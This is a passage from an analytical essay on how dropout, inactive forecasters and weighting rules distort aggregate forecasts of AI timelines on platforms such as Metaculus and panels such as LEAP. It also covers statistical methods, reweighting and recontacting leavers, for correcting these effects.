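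Oinonen and Paloviita found less cause for concern in the same survey. They thought changes in average uncertainty about inflation looked much the same for all respondents and for matched ones, although the figures for all respondents were somewhat more volatile at long horizons. The two studies measured uncertainty differently, and López-Pérez excluded distributions with too much probability in the open-ended top or bottom range. Oinonen and Paloviita also compared the two groups using charts of quarterly changes, where a small but persistent gap is easy to miss. A gap of half a percent a quarter would add up to about 10% in five years. The correlations suggest that some quarterly gaps were larger, so López-Pérez's result seems the better guide to how inaccurate measures of uncertainty can become.

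New members can also push uncertainty up. In the American survey, Clements found that first-time respondents tended to give wider distributions than experienced ones. For inflation in surveys taken late in the year, their variance was higher than other respondents' by about half the survey's usual variance. With one or two newcomers in a typical quarter, this would raise the survey's average variance by only about 2%. If a panel forecasting AI replaced a third of its members at once, the rise could be much larger, and readers might mistake it for growing doubt among experts.

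Turnover also seems to be highest when the forecasts matter most. Johnson and colleagues found that disagreement and irregular participation increased during economic stress. Clements cites later work by López-Pérez showing that fewer people answer the European survey when uncertainty is high, perhaps because forecasting then takes more effort. If AI experts behave similarly, composition effects would be largest just after a surprising new model is released, when a researcher might need hours to rethink a forecast that took ten minutes the month before.

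## What happens to an aggregate that keeps the forecasts of inactive people?

On an open platform, the aggregate can include forecasts from people who stopped paying attention years ago. How much these forecasts affect it depends on the platform's rules for old forecasts.

### Keeping, fading and withdrawing

Metaculus counts only each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. By default it withdraws an old forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, though forecasters can change that percentage.

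Because the limit is a percentage of a question's lifetime, forecasts expire later on questions that stay open longer. A forecast expires after about six weeks on a question with a 14-month lifetime and after 18 years on the question about general AI.

Forecasters have had little reason to refresh their old forecasts. When Metaculus introduced the button for reaffirming a forecast, it told users that pressing it would improve the aggregate but not affect their scores. Under the current rules, people stop earning a score once their forecast is withdrawn, which gives them some reason to come back. But this incentive is weak on a question that may not be scored for decades.

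The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site run by the American research organisation RAND, used the mean of all individual forecasts as the crowd forecast on a new question, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The organisers planned to give more weight to people with good records later. Forecasters couldn't delete a forecast, but they could quit a question, which ended their scoring from that day. The rules don't specify whether the crowd forecast still included their last forecast.

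The site has since closed, so all of its forecasters are now inactive. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions. The organisers scored 298 of the questions. Some of the other 111 may have been badly worded, and some may have been due to end after the site closed. A question that closes in 2199 needs a platform that lasts until then and people who keep forecasting on it.

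### Sixty inactive forecasters and forty active ones

Suppose 100 people forecast when general AI will arrive. Sixty are inactive, and 20 of them forecast 2050, 20 forecast 2060 and 20 forecast 2070. The other 40 are active and all forecast 2045. Then a surprising new model comes out, and the 40 active forecasters move to 2032.

If everyone counts equally, the median is 2050 both before and after the news. The 40 active people have the 40 earliest forecasts in either case, and the middle of the ranking falls among the inactive people. The published figure therefore stays the same even though the active people moved their forecast dates 13 years earlier.

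Now suppose each active forecaster counts three times as much as an inactive one. The active group then has 120 of the 180 units of weight, or two thirds, so the median moves from 2045 to the active group's forecast of 2032. It would also be 2032 if the 60 inactive people had never taken part.

| Rule | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 2050 | 2050 | 2054 | 2049 |
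| Active forecasters count three times | 2045 | 2032 | 2050 | 2041 |
| Only active forecasters count | 2045 | 2032 | 2045 | 2032 |

The mean always moves when the active group changes its forecast, by the size of that change multiplied by the group's share of the weight. The median depends on which group has more than half the weight. In this example, the active group has more than half once each member counts more than 1.5 times as much as an inactive person. After the news, the median is 2050 if active members count 1.4 times as much and 2032 if they count 1.6 times as much, so a small change in weighting can move the published date by 18 years.

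Real aggregates usually change less abruptly. On questions about dates, each Metaculus forecaster gives a probability distribution, and the site combines these using its weights before finding the median. Because the distributions overlap, the median moves more gradually.

Fading old forecasts therefore shifts control of the aggregate from the inactive people to the active ones. This is an improvement if the inactive people would have reacted to the news as the active ones did. It's less clearly an improvement if the 40 stayed because they were always more excitable about AI, since the aggregate then has the same bias as a panel that drops people who leave. We can't determine which is true from the forecasts alone.

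### Three measures of concentration

Anyone with a question's forecast history can check how few people an aggregate depends on. One measure is the share of the weight held by people who have forecast or updated in the past year. Another is the share held by the ten people with the most weight. The third is the effective number of forecasters, meaning the size of an equally weighted group that would give the same precision:

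effective number = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If two people have weights of 3 and 1, the effective number of forecasters is 4² ÷ (9 + 1), or 1.6. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted mean and assumes that people's errors are equally large and independent. Forecasters read the same news and often each other's comments, so their errors are correlated and the crowd is generally less precise than the formula implies.

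In the example with 100 people, counting the active ones three times reduces the effective number of forecasters from 100 to 77, and the ten forecasters with the most weight hold 17% of it. The 40 active people together hold two-thirds of the weight, so they completely determine the median. You can't tell this from the first two figures, neither of which looks alarming, so it's worth calculating all three.

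Metaculus concentrates weight much more than this. A forecast's weight is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the square root of *n*, where *n* is the forecast's place in the ranking, with the oldest at 1. Among 100 people, the newest 40 would hold about 92% of the weight. The effective number for the whole crowd is roughly four times the square root of the number of forecasters, minus six, so doubling the effective number takes about four times as many people.

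| Forecasters | Newest forecasters who hold half the weight | Share held by the newest ten | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 7 | 69% | 17 |
| 100 | 12 | 43% | 34 |
| 500 | 29 | 21% | 83 |
| 1,900 | 59 | 11% | 168 |

These figures assume that every forecast still stands. If some people have withdrawn, the effective number is lower.

### The question about general AI

The last row describes a question about the size of the Metaculus question on general AI, which around 1,900 people have answered. About 59 of their forecasts carry half the weight in the aggregate, while the oldest 950 together carry about two millionths of it.

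Ines's January 2021 forecast of 2045 therefore has so little weight that the aggregate would barely change if Metaculus withdrew it in 2038. If 200 of the surviving forecasts are older than hers, the newest forecast has about six trillion times as much weight as hers.

Ines's forecast lost its weight because so many people forecast after her. Metaculus weights forecasts by their order and ignores the time between them. If nobody else had forecast on the question since January 2021, hers would still be the heaviest, even though it is nearly six years old.

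The number of people active in the past year isn't public, but their weight can be roughly estimated from the forecaster counts. About 1,800 people had forecast by late October 2025, so about 100 have joined since. These new forecasters all rank ahead of anyone who has been inactive for the whole year, so they would hold about 70% of the weight even if none of the earlier 1,800 had updated. If some had, people active in the past year would hold more. Both counts are rounded, and if only 50 people joined, the minimum weight of people active in the past year would be about 45%.

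This makes the question's recent history hard to interpret. Longterm Wiki's copy of its page shows an estimate of September 2032 in March 2026, also with about 1,800 forecasters. The estimate is now April 2030. About 100 newcomers could have caused the whole shift without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. It could equally have come from a few hundred earlier forecasters who updated after the year's new models came out. In the first case, the shift would be a composition effect, although the newcomers may well have been reacting to real news.

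A related question is about when the first "weakly general" AI system, meaning one that passes a less demanding set of tests, will be announced. In June 2026 the question had about 1,700 forecasters, and Metaculus listed an estimate of 23 June 2028. A July listing puts the Metaculus estimate at 3 September 2027, almost ten months earlier. About 55 people would hold half the weight on a question of that size, so a few dozen could have produced most of the change, but the total of 1,700 doesn't show whether they did.

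The newest forecasters may not be especially committed either. In early 2025, more than 17,000 people registered for a contest that the site ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, according to Metaculus (2025). If 60 of them had also forecast on the question about general AI in the same week, they would have taken about half the weight from everyone who had followed it for years. There's no evidence that this happened, but the weighting would not have prevented it.

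The average number of forecasts per person is slightly more informative than the headline count of forecasters. Outsiders can calculate it from the site's public data, which include the number of forecasters and the number of forecasts on each question, according to a technical notice from Metaculus. An average close to one would mean that hardly anyone forecasts again. A higher average is more ambiguous, because one person who updates every day can raise it even when most of the others are inactive.

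### A century-long question after its launch

A full history is available for *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years* (RyanBeck, 2022), a question in Metaculus's 2022 tournament on human progress. Metaculus left the public part of the tournament open after reporting its results. The question covers the world economy rather than AI, but its answer is similarly distant. One part asks for average annual growth from 2020 to 2122. It opened in October 2022 and closes in January 2123, so by default an abandoned forecast lasts about ten years.

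Interest in the distant date was low from the start. By the end of April 2023, 32 people had forecast growth to 2023, which had a prize for accuracy, and 12 had forecast growth to 2122.

Participation on the 2122 part seems to have grown steadily, but very few people came back to revise their forecasts. Seven people joined in 2022, 16 in 2023, eight in 2024 and two in January 2025. The aggregate's history to March 2025 has 44 entries, and 33 of them are first forecasts. Another eight came within about two minutes of a first forecast or of one another, so they are probably from newcomers adjusting their forecasts. That leaves three later revisions in 29 months, two of them on the same day.

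By March 2025, at least 21 of the 33 forecasters had done nothing on this part of the question for a year. A chart of the forecaster count would still show a rising line and no sign of attrition. The inactive forecasters may all have been content with their forecasts, since a year's news should rarely change anyone's view of growth over a century. Leaving a forecast unchanged for that long would be much harder to justify on a question about AI.

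| Measure, March 2025 | If everyone counted equally | With Metaculus weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by people active in the past year | 27% to 36% | 64% to 76% |
| Share held by the ten heaviest | 30% | 69% |
| Effective number of forecasters | 33 | 17 |

The shares in the first row are ranges because the people who made the three revisions could be either recent joiners or earlier ones.

Since so few people revised their forecasts, nearly all the movement in this aggregate came from new forecasters joining. Three people had forecast by 24 October 2022, and their median was 4.0% growth a year. A fourth joined the next day and raised the median to 10.2%. The jump misled nobody because the site was still hiding the aggregate from visitors to avoid influencing early forecasters.

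Later jumps in the median were smaller but visible. It rose from 4.4% to 5.2% when the 23rd person joined in December 2023, then fell to 4.3% when the 24th joined in February 2024. Over a century, growth of 5.2% a year instead of 4.4% would make the world's average income in 2122 more than twice as high. None of the three later revisions moved the median by more than half a percentage point.

The weighting makes such jumps larger. The 23rd forecaster held about 12% of the weight on arrival, compared with 4% under equal weighting. On a question with few visitors, each new forecaster can therefore shift the aggregate noticeably and keep most of that influence until another one arrives, which may take months.

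### Does a small group have to be worse?

An aggregate that depends on 17 people, or even 168, might still be good if they are good forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested something close to this using the site's resolved yes-or-no questions. For each question, the employee ranked the forecasters by their record before the question opened and formed groups of the best five, ten, and so on up to 30. The employee then recalculated the aggregate for each group, with the usual recency weighting, and compared its Brier score with the scores for the whole crowd and for everyone outside the group.

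The small elite groups almost never beat the whole crowd on average. The best five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined, while the best 30 did better on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more than 200, the rest of the crowd did better than any of the elite groups. The results for large crowds are less certain because only 175 questions had at least 200 forecasters, compared with 1,033 that had at least 50.

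Groups chosen at random did much worse than a group of the best forecasters, and neither did as well as the full crowd. If people leave for reasons unrelated to skill, those who remain resemble a random group. If the better forecasters tend to stay, as some of the evidence from geopolitics suggests, the remaining group performs somewhere between a random group and the best forecasters.

Dropping the five to 30 people with the lowest reputations didn't help either. When the analyst tried it, the aggregate became slightly less accurate. One explanation is that newcomers start with a low reputation, so the filter may have removed beginners rather than bad forecasters. Another is that a poor forecast can still move the aggregate in the right direction. *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* gives the example of someone who thinks a crowd's forecast of 90% is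 much too high and says 5%.

The whole crowd's record is also hard for any one person to match. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the site's aggregate scored in the 99.5th percentile in a large annual contest in 2023 and in the 97.7th in 2024. An aggregate dominated by two or three enthusiasts would probably do much worse.

By contrast, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reports that 50 selected forecasters consistently outperformed the crowd throughout the 2024 season. This group was larger than any in the Metaculus test. The organisers paid its members each month to work on assigned topics, so their forecasts were probably fresher than most. If the crowd's forecast was still a simple mean of everyone's latest number, it gave full weight to people who had stopped updating, whereas the crowd forecast in the Metaculus test gave older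 forecasts less weight. RAND's result may therefore owe as much to stale forecasts in the crowd as to the skill of the 50.

The elite forecasters in the Metaculus test also differ from a real remnant in ways that could favour either side. They had good records but had not necessarily kept their forecasts up to date, and the analyst noted that a large crowd has an advantage on a long question because somebody is always updating. A remnant wouldn't have that handicap, because its members are active by definition. But the analyst selected the elite groups for accuracy, while a remnant is made up of whoever is still interested.

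The test's biggest limitation for AI timelines is that it covered only yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The analyst suspected that forecasts of dates and quantities would behave differently. On a yes-or-no question, every forecast lies between 0% and 100%, and most people have usually seen some of the same evidence by the end. Active forecasters can differ by decades about when general AI will arrive, and no outcome has yet shown who is right, so the aggregate could depend more on the views of the few dozen people who hold most of the weight than on their forecasting skill.

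## What can reweighting repair?

When only a small group of participants remains active, the analyst can still choose how much each person's forecast counts toward the aggregate. Suppose a panel keeps all its computer scientists but only half its economists. Counting each remaining economist twice restores the original balance of professions, but it restores the balance of opinion only if the economists who stayed hold similar views to those who left.

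### Letting stayers stand in for leavers

The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which weights each stayer by one over the estimated probability that such a person stayed. It takes four steps:

1. List everyone who answered the first wave and mark who also answered the later one.
2. Estimate each person's probability of staying from what the first wave recorded, such as profession, employer, age and first forecast.
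3. Give each stayer a weight of one divided by that probability.
4. Recalculate the aggregate from the stayers' new forecasts, using these weights.

If people fall into a few groups, the probability of staying is the share of each group who stayed. When there are many characteristics to account for, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, an equation that turns a person's characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1.

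Suppose 160 people forecast when general AI will arrive, 60 from industry and 100 from universities. A year later, 30 of the industry staff and 10 of the academics answer again. Half of the industry staff stayed, so each one who stayed gets a weight of 2. One in ten academics stayed, so each of those gets a weight of 10. The remaining industry staff now give an average date of 2036, and the remaining academics 2046. The plain mean of the 40 forecasts is 2038.5, but the weighted mean is about 2042, because the 10 academics represent 100 people.

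The model of who stayed should include first forecasts because they are the best record of what the leavers thought. They also provide a check on the model, which is wrong if the stayers' weighted first forecasts don't average about the same as those of the whole first wave.

Reweighting would probably not cancel the rise in forecasts on LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040. The experts who answered twice averaged 7.86 on the ten-level scale the first time and 8.06 the second, a rise of 0.20. The first average for all Wave 1 experts was likely between 7.81 and 7.89, within 0.05 of 7.86. Weights that closed this gap would probably move the second average by 0.05 or less, since a person's first forecast only partly predicts their second.

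Metaculus could also use this method, because it knows when each person joined and what they first forecast. If 20 people joined the question about general AI in the same month as Ines and two of them still update, each of those two could count ten times. But the reweighted forecast would represent everyone who happened to find the question in January 2021, whereas a panel's would represent a list of people its organisers wanted to hear from.

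### When stayers make poor stand-ins

Reweighting works only if forecasts are missing at random. If forecasters who left would now answer differently from those who stayed and have the same recorded characteristics, reweighting can make the aggregate worse.

Suppose the 90 academics in the example stopped answering because they took jobs at AI companies and would now say 2030 on average, while the 30 industry staff who left still agree with those who stayed. The true mean for all 160 people is then about 2033. The plain mean of the stayers is about five years too late, and the weighted mean is nine years too late. The weighted mean is worse because the weights give most of the influence to the ten remaining academics, whose views now differ from those of the academics who left. The first-wave records don't show this difference.

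Reweighting also requires that some forecasters of every kind stay. Murphy and colleagues counted 20 industry experts who worked for five leading AI companies. If all 20 left, no weighting could recover their views, and if only one stayed, that person's forecasts would have to represent all 20. An analyst could merge this group with the other industry experts, but only by assuming that people at the leading companies think like people elsewhere in the industry.

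This problem arises quickly in small samples. The 49 machine-learning researchers whom Zhang and colleagues followed from 2016 to 2019 would need an average weight of about seven to represent the original 352. Dividing the 49 by continent, seniority and early or late first forecast could easily leave some groups with one person or none.

### The cost in precision

Weighting usually makes an aggregate noisier because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. In the example, the weights of 2 and 10 become 0.5 and 2.5 when rescaled to average one. With thirty people at 0.5 and ten at 2.5, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. That is 40² ÷ 70, or about 23 equally weighted people.

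If individual dates have a standard deviation of ten years, reweighting raises the standard error of the mean from 1.6 years to 2.1. That increase is small compared with the bias of nearly four years that reweighting removes. But if academics and industry staff gave the same dates, reweighting would raise the standard error without removing any bias. The most useful characteristics for reweighting therefore predict both who stays and what they forecast.

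Analysts often limit the largest weights as a compromise. The table shows the example with each academic counting three times as much as each industry member, instead of five times.

| Weight of an academic compared with an industry member | Mean date | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2038.5 | 40 |
| Three times | 2041.0 | 30 |
| Five times | 2042.3 | 23 |

Weights also grow more unequal as a panel ages. If 99% of one group and 95% of another stay after each survey, the difference hardly matters at first. After 35 more surveys, which would take LEAP to Wave 36, about 70% of the first group and 17% of the second would remain. Each remaining member of the second group would then need more than four times the weight of a remaining member of the first.

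### How LEAP weights its experts

LEAP's published results use a method called raking to correct for differences between the experts whom the institute invited and those who agreed to take part. These differences arise before anyone drops out. Raking adjusts weights step by step until the sample matches known totals on several characteristics. Unlike inverse probability weighting, it needs only those totals, not a record for each person who left.

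Suppose 100 people respond. Twenty-eight have ties to effective altruism and eight work at top AI labs; four people are in both groups. The target shares are 14% and 18%, respectively. The analyst first halves the weight of everyone tied to effective altruism and raises the other weights to compensate. This hits the first target, but lab staff now make up only 7% of the weighted sample. Raising their share to 18% pushes the share tied to effective altruism back up to 16%, so the analyst repeats both adjustments. After this second round, both shares are within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets.

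The result depends heavily on the four lab staff with no ties to effective altruism, who each get a weight of about 3.3. Respondents who have such ties but don't work at a lab each get about 0.4. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 76.

Murphy and colleagues raked on eight characteristics: experience, age, gender, continent, education, field, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. The table shows some of the results for Wave 1.

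| Characteristic | Target | Respondents before weighting | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

Reweighting moved most of the figures close to their targets. The share with postgraduate degrees moved slightly away from its target, which can happen when correcting for one characteristic shifts another.

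Choosing the targets requires judgement, because no census of AI experts exists. Industry staff made up 36% of the institute's initial list and policy experts 16%, but the institute gave each of its four fields a quarter of the weight. Someone could reasonably choose different targets if they thought that people building AI deserved more influence than economists.

Weighting barely changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast and expressed each difference in standard deviations of the individual answers. In all three waves, the typical difference for experts was zero. The largest was 0.38 standard deviations, on one forecast in the second wave. If the answers to a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this would be a difference of about eight points.

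Medians may understate the effect of weighting. Forecasters like round numbers, and if many of them answer 20%, the median can stay at exactly 20% even when the weights on either side change a good deal. Comparing weighted and unweighted means would be more sensitive.

### Matching affiliations without matching views

The small effect of weighting suggests that imbalances in the characteristics the institute used did not distort the results much. It is weaker evidence about other ways in which people who take part might differ from people who don't. LEAP's professions gave similar forecasts, so changing their shares could not have moved the medians far. If enthusiasm for AI affects both participation and forecasts, raking corrects for it only as far as age, employer and the other six characteristics reflect it.

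Ties to effective altruism are a rough guide to opinion. The institute counted people who endorse the movement, people whose employer has ever had funding ties to it, and people who work on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. A researcher who studies AI safety and dislikes effective altruism would count as tied to it. Murphy and colleagues chose this broad definition to get an upper bound, and they point out that people in the movement often disagree.

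Even with a perfect label, the members of a group who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose lab staff who join the panel expect general AI in 2034 on average, while those who decline expect it in 2030. Doubling the weight of lab staff from 8% to 16% gives more influence to those who joined but still leaves out the views of those who declined.

LEAP's sample of the public shows the same limitation more clearly. The institute recruited most of the sample from people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It then weighted the sample to match the American population by age, gender, race, income, education and political party. The weighted sample has about the right share of Republicans, but they are still mostly people who were highly engaged in earlier studies.

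None of this tests whether the experts who left LEAP later resemble those who stayed. If the institute rakes every wave to the same targets, each field will keep its quarter of the weight however many of its members leave. This keeps uneven losses from gradually turning LEAP into a panel of policy experts or economists. But suppose that, of the 20 experts at leading AI companies, the 12 with the shortest timelines leave. The weights of the other eight would rise to fill the gap, and the panel would seem to represent the leading companies as well as before.

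The institute could improve its weights by adding first forecasts, which it already has, to the raking characteristics. For example, if 20% of the experts in Wave 1 thought that AI would most likely reach level 9 or 10, it could weight the Wave 8 respondents so that those who gave that answer in Wave 1 still made up 20%. This would correct for any link between first forecasts and leaving, but not for changes of mind that led people to leave.

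### Correcting the average instead of the people

Economists have also tried leaving everyone's weight alone and correcting the resulting average. Capistrán and Timmermann proposed this for surveys in which forecasters constantly come and go. Their formula is:

corrected forecast = α + β × simple average of the submitted forecasts

The analyst estimates α and β by regressing past outcomes on the average forecasts. If a survey's record gives an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.75, an average inflation forecast of 4% becomes 3.5%, while an average of 2% stays at 2%.

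A regression on the panel's past record can correct some of the damage from attrition without any information about the people who left. If those who remain always forecast half a point too high, the regression will estimate that error and subtract it. But the error has to be stable, and if a different kind of person leaves next year, the old correction may no longer fit.

The best β also depends on the size of the panel. In a simple model that Capistrán and Timmermann use to explain β, forecasters all see the same signal about the outcome, and each adds independent noise. If the signal and the noise vary equally, the best β for n forecasters is n/(n + 1). That is 0.95 for 20 forecasters and 0.8 for four, because a small group's average contains more noise and has to be pulled further towards the long-run mean. A β estimated when a panel had 20 members would be too high after 16 of them had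 left.

The method's main attraction is that it needs little data. A more ambitious alternative, estimating the best weight for each forecaster, requires knowing how each person's errors relate to everyone else's. A panel of 20 has 190 pairs, and many pairs may never have answered in the same quarter. Analysts can drop everyone with a short history, but then they lose those people's forecasts.

Capistrán and Timmermann tested the methods on simulated panels of 20 forecasters who came and went like the members of the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Frequent participants who answered one quarter had an 84% chance of answering the next. Infrequent participants who missed a quarter had a 97% chance of missing the next. When forecasts were unbiased and the simple average was already the best combination, the correction made no difference over 100 periods. When half of the forecasters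 were biased and the average also needed rescaling, the correction cut the mean squared error by 41%, while estimating individual weights cut it by about 1%.

The gains in real inflation forecasts were smaller but still useful at longer range. For forecasts four quarters ahead, judged against the first official figures, the typical error of the simple average was 1.15 percentage points. The correction reduced it to 0.98, and to 0.93 when the regression used only the latest 30 observations. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the simple average's error was 0.90, and the two versions of the correction gave 0.90 and 0.88. One of the methods that estimated individual weights did much worse at that range, with an error of 11.5 points.

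The advantage of using recent observations suggests that the bias changed over time. In *Discussion of "Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts"*, Zhu asked how the correction would cope with structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. A correction based on a shorter history adapts faster after a break, but it is estimated from fewer outcomes.

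Across 14 economic variables, the simple average was very hard to beat. The most successful alternative applied the correction only when it improved the fit to past data enough to justify estimating two extra numbers. It beat the simple average for nearly half the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment.

### Filling the gaps

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried filling in the missing forecasts. They assumed that each person has an underlying view that drifts over time, and that each forecast equals this view plus some noise:

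forecast = underlying view + noise

next underlying view = current underlying view + random step

The analyst doesn't know how large the noise and the steps usually are, so an expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess at both. It uses the guess to estimate the underlying views, uses those views to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes. Suppose someone says 2045 in the first wave, misses the next two, and says 2039 in the fourth. If there is little noise, the method fills the gap with roughly 2043 and 2041.

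This method works only for people who come back. Ines never did, so there is no second forecast to draw a line to. The method also treats each person separately, so if a surprising new model came out between the second and third waves and everyone else's dates suddenly moved earlier, the filled-in dates would still change smoothly.

In the simulations, filling the gaps and then estimating individual weights usually beat the simple average by a modest amount, but with the real surveys it didn't.

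To weight people by their chance of staying, it helps to know what predicts it. Capistrán and Timmermann studied this among people who had made at least ten forecasts. For many of the variables being forecast, people with longer records were less likely to leave. Poor past accuracy was a significant predictor for only a few variables, and often in the unexpected direction, with less accurate people more likely to stay. A model of who leaves such a survey should therefore include length of participation but may gain little from including accuracy. These patterns may not hold for people who left before their tenth forecast.

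### Keeping a place for absent forecasters

Johnson and colleagues use the forecasts of those who remain to infer what an absent person would say. They assume that every member has a current view in every round, whether or not the member submits it. Two equations do most of the work. In words, they are:

rule for the people present = rule for the full panel, averaged over what the absent people would probably say given the views of those present

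combined forecast = rule for the people present, averaged over the range of outcomes that each of them considers possible

In a simplified case, one forecaster says 2040 and another says 2050, so their average is 2045. In the next wave, the first moves to 2034 and the second doesn't answer. If their forecasts normally vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5, the best guess is that the second forecaster has moved half as far, to 2047.

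| Treatment of the absent person | Assumed date | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | None | 2034 |
| Keep their last forecast | 2050 | 2042 |
| Infer it, with a correlation of 0.5 | 2047 | 2040.5 |
| Infer it, with a correlation of 0.99 | 2044 | 2039 |

Dropping the absent person moves the average by 11 years, although the only person who answered moved their forecast by six. Keeping the absent person in the average with their old forecast assumes that they learned nothing from the news. Using the inferred dates allows for a reaction to the news while preserving the absent person's tendency to give later dates than the other forecaster.

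The full method also updates each forecaster's weight after every outcome. When someone leaves, their weight passes mainly to the people whose forecasts best predict theirs. If nobody's forecasts predict theirs, the weight goes into a constant term. The combined forecast also becomes less certain, because a guess about someone's view is less informative than their actual answer. This avoids the artificial jumps in uncertainty that a departure can otherwise cause.

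Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 99 quarters of inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, using the first 42 for training. With an assumed correlation of 0.99, the method's typical error was 7% to 8% smaller than a simple average's. Carrying forward each absent forecaster's last forecast gave an error 3% larger than the simple average's.

The stated probabilities improved more. Over the 57 test quarters, the method assigned on average about 1.8 times as much probability to inflation near its actual level as the simple average did. Most of the gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, when forecasters disagreed most and the panel was unstable.

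How much the method improves typical error depends on the assumed correlation between forecasters, which the researchers set in advance at the same value for every pair. The table compares the method's typical error with a simple average's. The ranges cover three starting weights for people who join or return.

| Assumed correlation | Inflation, 16 forecasters | Inflation, 20 forecasters | Unemployment, 16 forecasters |
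|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% to 16% larger | 9% to 11% larger | 30% to 38% smaller |
| 0.99 | 7% to 8% smaller | 2% to 4% smaller | 5% smaller to 7% larger |

A high correlation worked for inflation and a correlation of zero worked for unemployment. Johnson and colleagues suggest that faster adaptation helps when forecasting unemployment, but they describe the setting in that test as controlling persistence, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Either way, an analyst choosing a setting before seeing any outcomes could have chosen badly. The probabilities were more robust, and beat those from the simple average at every setting in the table.

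Adding just four forecasters also cut the gain for inflation by more than half. The original 16 were among the most regular of over 130 participants, so the test provides little evidence about people who answered a few times and then stopped. The method doesn't model why people miss rounds. It assumes that an absent person's views keep their usual relationship to everyone else's. That assumption would fail for someone who left after losing faith in AI progress.

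### Questions with no outcomes yet

These methods depend on a long series of outcomes. Capistrán and Timmermann used 30 past forecasts to get started, and Johnson and colleagues used more than ten years of quarterly data. A question about AI's impact by 2040 has no outcomes yet and will have only one. Even an AI question that resolved every year would take 30 years to produce 30 outcomes.

Some of the inference about absent people could still work, because it depends on earlier forecasts, not outcomes. LEAP's organisers plan to repeat some questions once a year. Three or four answers per person would be too few to estimate how closely any two panellists move together on one question, but the organisers could pool many questions. They could also use the people who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 to see how second forecasts depended on first forecasts and profession, then predict what each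 leaver would have said in Wave 8. This assumes that leavers changed their minds in the same way as similar stayers, which is also the central weakness of inverse probability weighting.

Applying a bias correction from short-term questions to long-running ones would be riskier. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was about seven percentage points too high on a software engineering test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Raising forecasts to correct the second error would have made the first worse. It is even less clear how to convert an error in forecasting a test score twelve months ahead into a correction, in years, to a forecast for general AI.

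The obvious substitute is to give more weight to people who do well on short-term questions. Murphy and colleagues suggest relying on such people as one possible way to judge long-run forecasts, and they included both short-term and long-term questions in LEAP to study the connection. The approach assumes that short-term scores reflect skill more than luck, and that the same skill helps with questions that resolve decades from now.

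There is little evidence for the second assumption. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly designed to look for a link between short-term accuracy and long-run forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were close to zero, so weighting by accuracy would barely have changed the average estimates. This doesn't show whether the more accurate forecasters were right about 2100.

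Luck is a particular problem with AI questions because a single trend can decide many of them, as with the tournament's four AI questions. After a year of unexpectedly fast progress, weighting by accuracy would move the panel's forecast date for general AI towards the dates given by people who generally expect rapid progress. If progress then slowed, the same weights would favour the wrong people.

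The choice of short-term questions can also determine which forecasters get more weight. On the tournament's four resolved AI questions, the experts gave higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than the superforecasters did. If an analyst weighted each group in inverse proportion to the Brier score of its average probabilities on those four questions, an expert would count about 1.4 times as much as a superforecaster. Over all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate, so their weights would be roughly equal. Organisers who plan to weight by accuracy should therefore choose the scoring questions before they know which group those questions favour.

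## What can asking again repair?

Weighting methods estimate absent forecasters' current views from their old answers or other people's new ones. Re-elicitation, or asking for a fresh forecast on an old question, replaces some of those estimates with actual answers. Organisers can do it in at least four ways.

| Method | What it estimates | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recontact a random sample of leavers | What the first-wave group thinks now | Tracing and paying a few dozen people | Some leavers still won't reply |
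| Report change only among people who answered twice | How stayers changed their minds | Repeating the question word for word | No current figure for the whole group |
| Recruit a refreshment sample | What the panel's original population thinks now | Recruiting hundreds of new people | The population may have changed, and few may accept |
| Use AI forecasters | What an AI system predicts | Computing time | No direct evidence of what people think |

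### Going back to some of the leavers

If a panel loses 80 members, its organisers can pick 20 of them at random and put much more effort into reaching each one, instead of trying to win back all 80. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this design in 1946. The *Census Sub Sampling Method Report*, from the American agricultural statistics service (NASS), summarises it as starting with a cheap method for everyone, then using a more expensive one on a sample of the people who haven't replied.

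Suppose 200 people once forecast when general AI will arrive, and 120 of them answer the latest wave, with an average of 2045. The organisers phone 20 of the 80 leavers and offer each of them $150 to answer one question. All 20 answer, and their average is 2053. Each of them represents four leavers, so the estimate for the original group is:

0.6 × 2045 + 0.4 × 2053 = 2048.2

The stayers' average was about three years too early. The organisers learned this by spending $3,000 and making some phone calls, without assuming anything about why people left. If individual dates have a standard deviation of ten years, the random choice of 20 people adds a standard error of about 0.8 years.

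The organisers must choose the 20 at random. If they emailed all 80 and used the first 20 replies, they would probably hear from the leavers who had come closest to staying.

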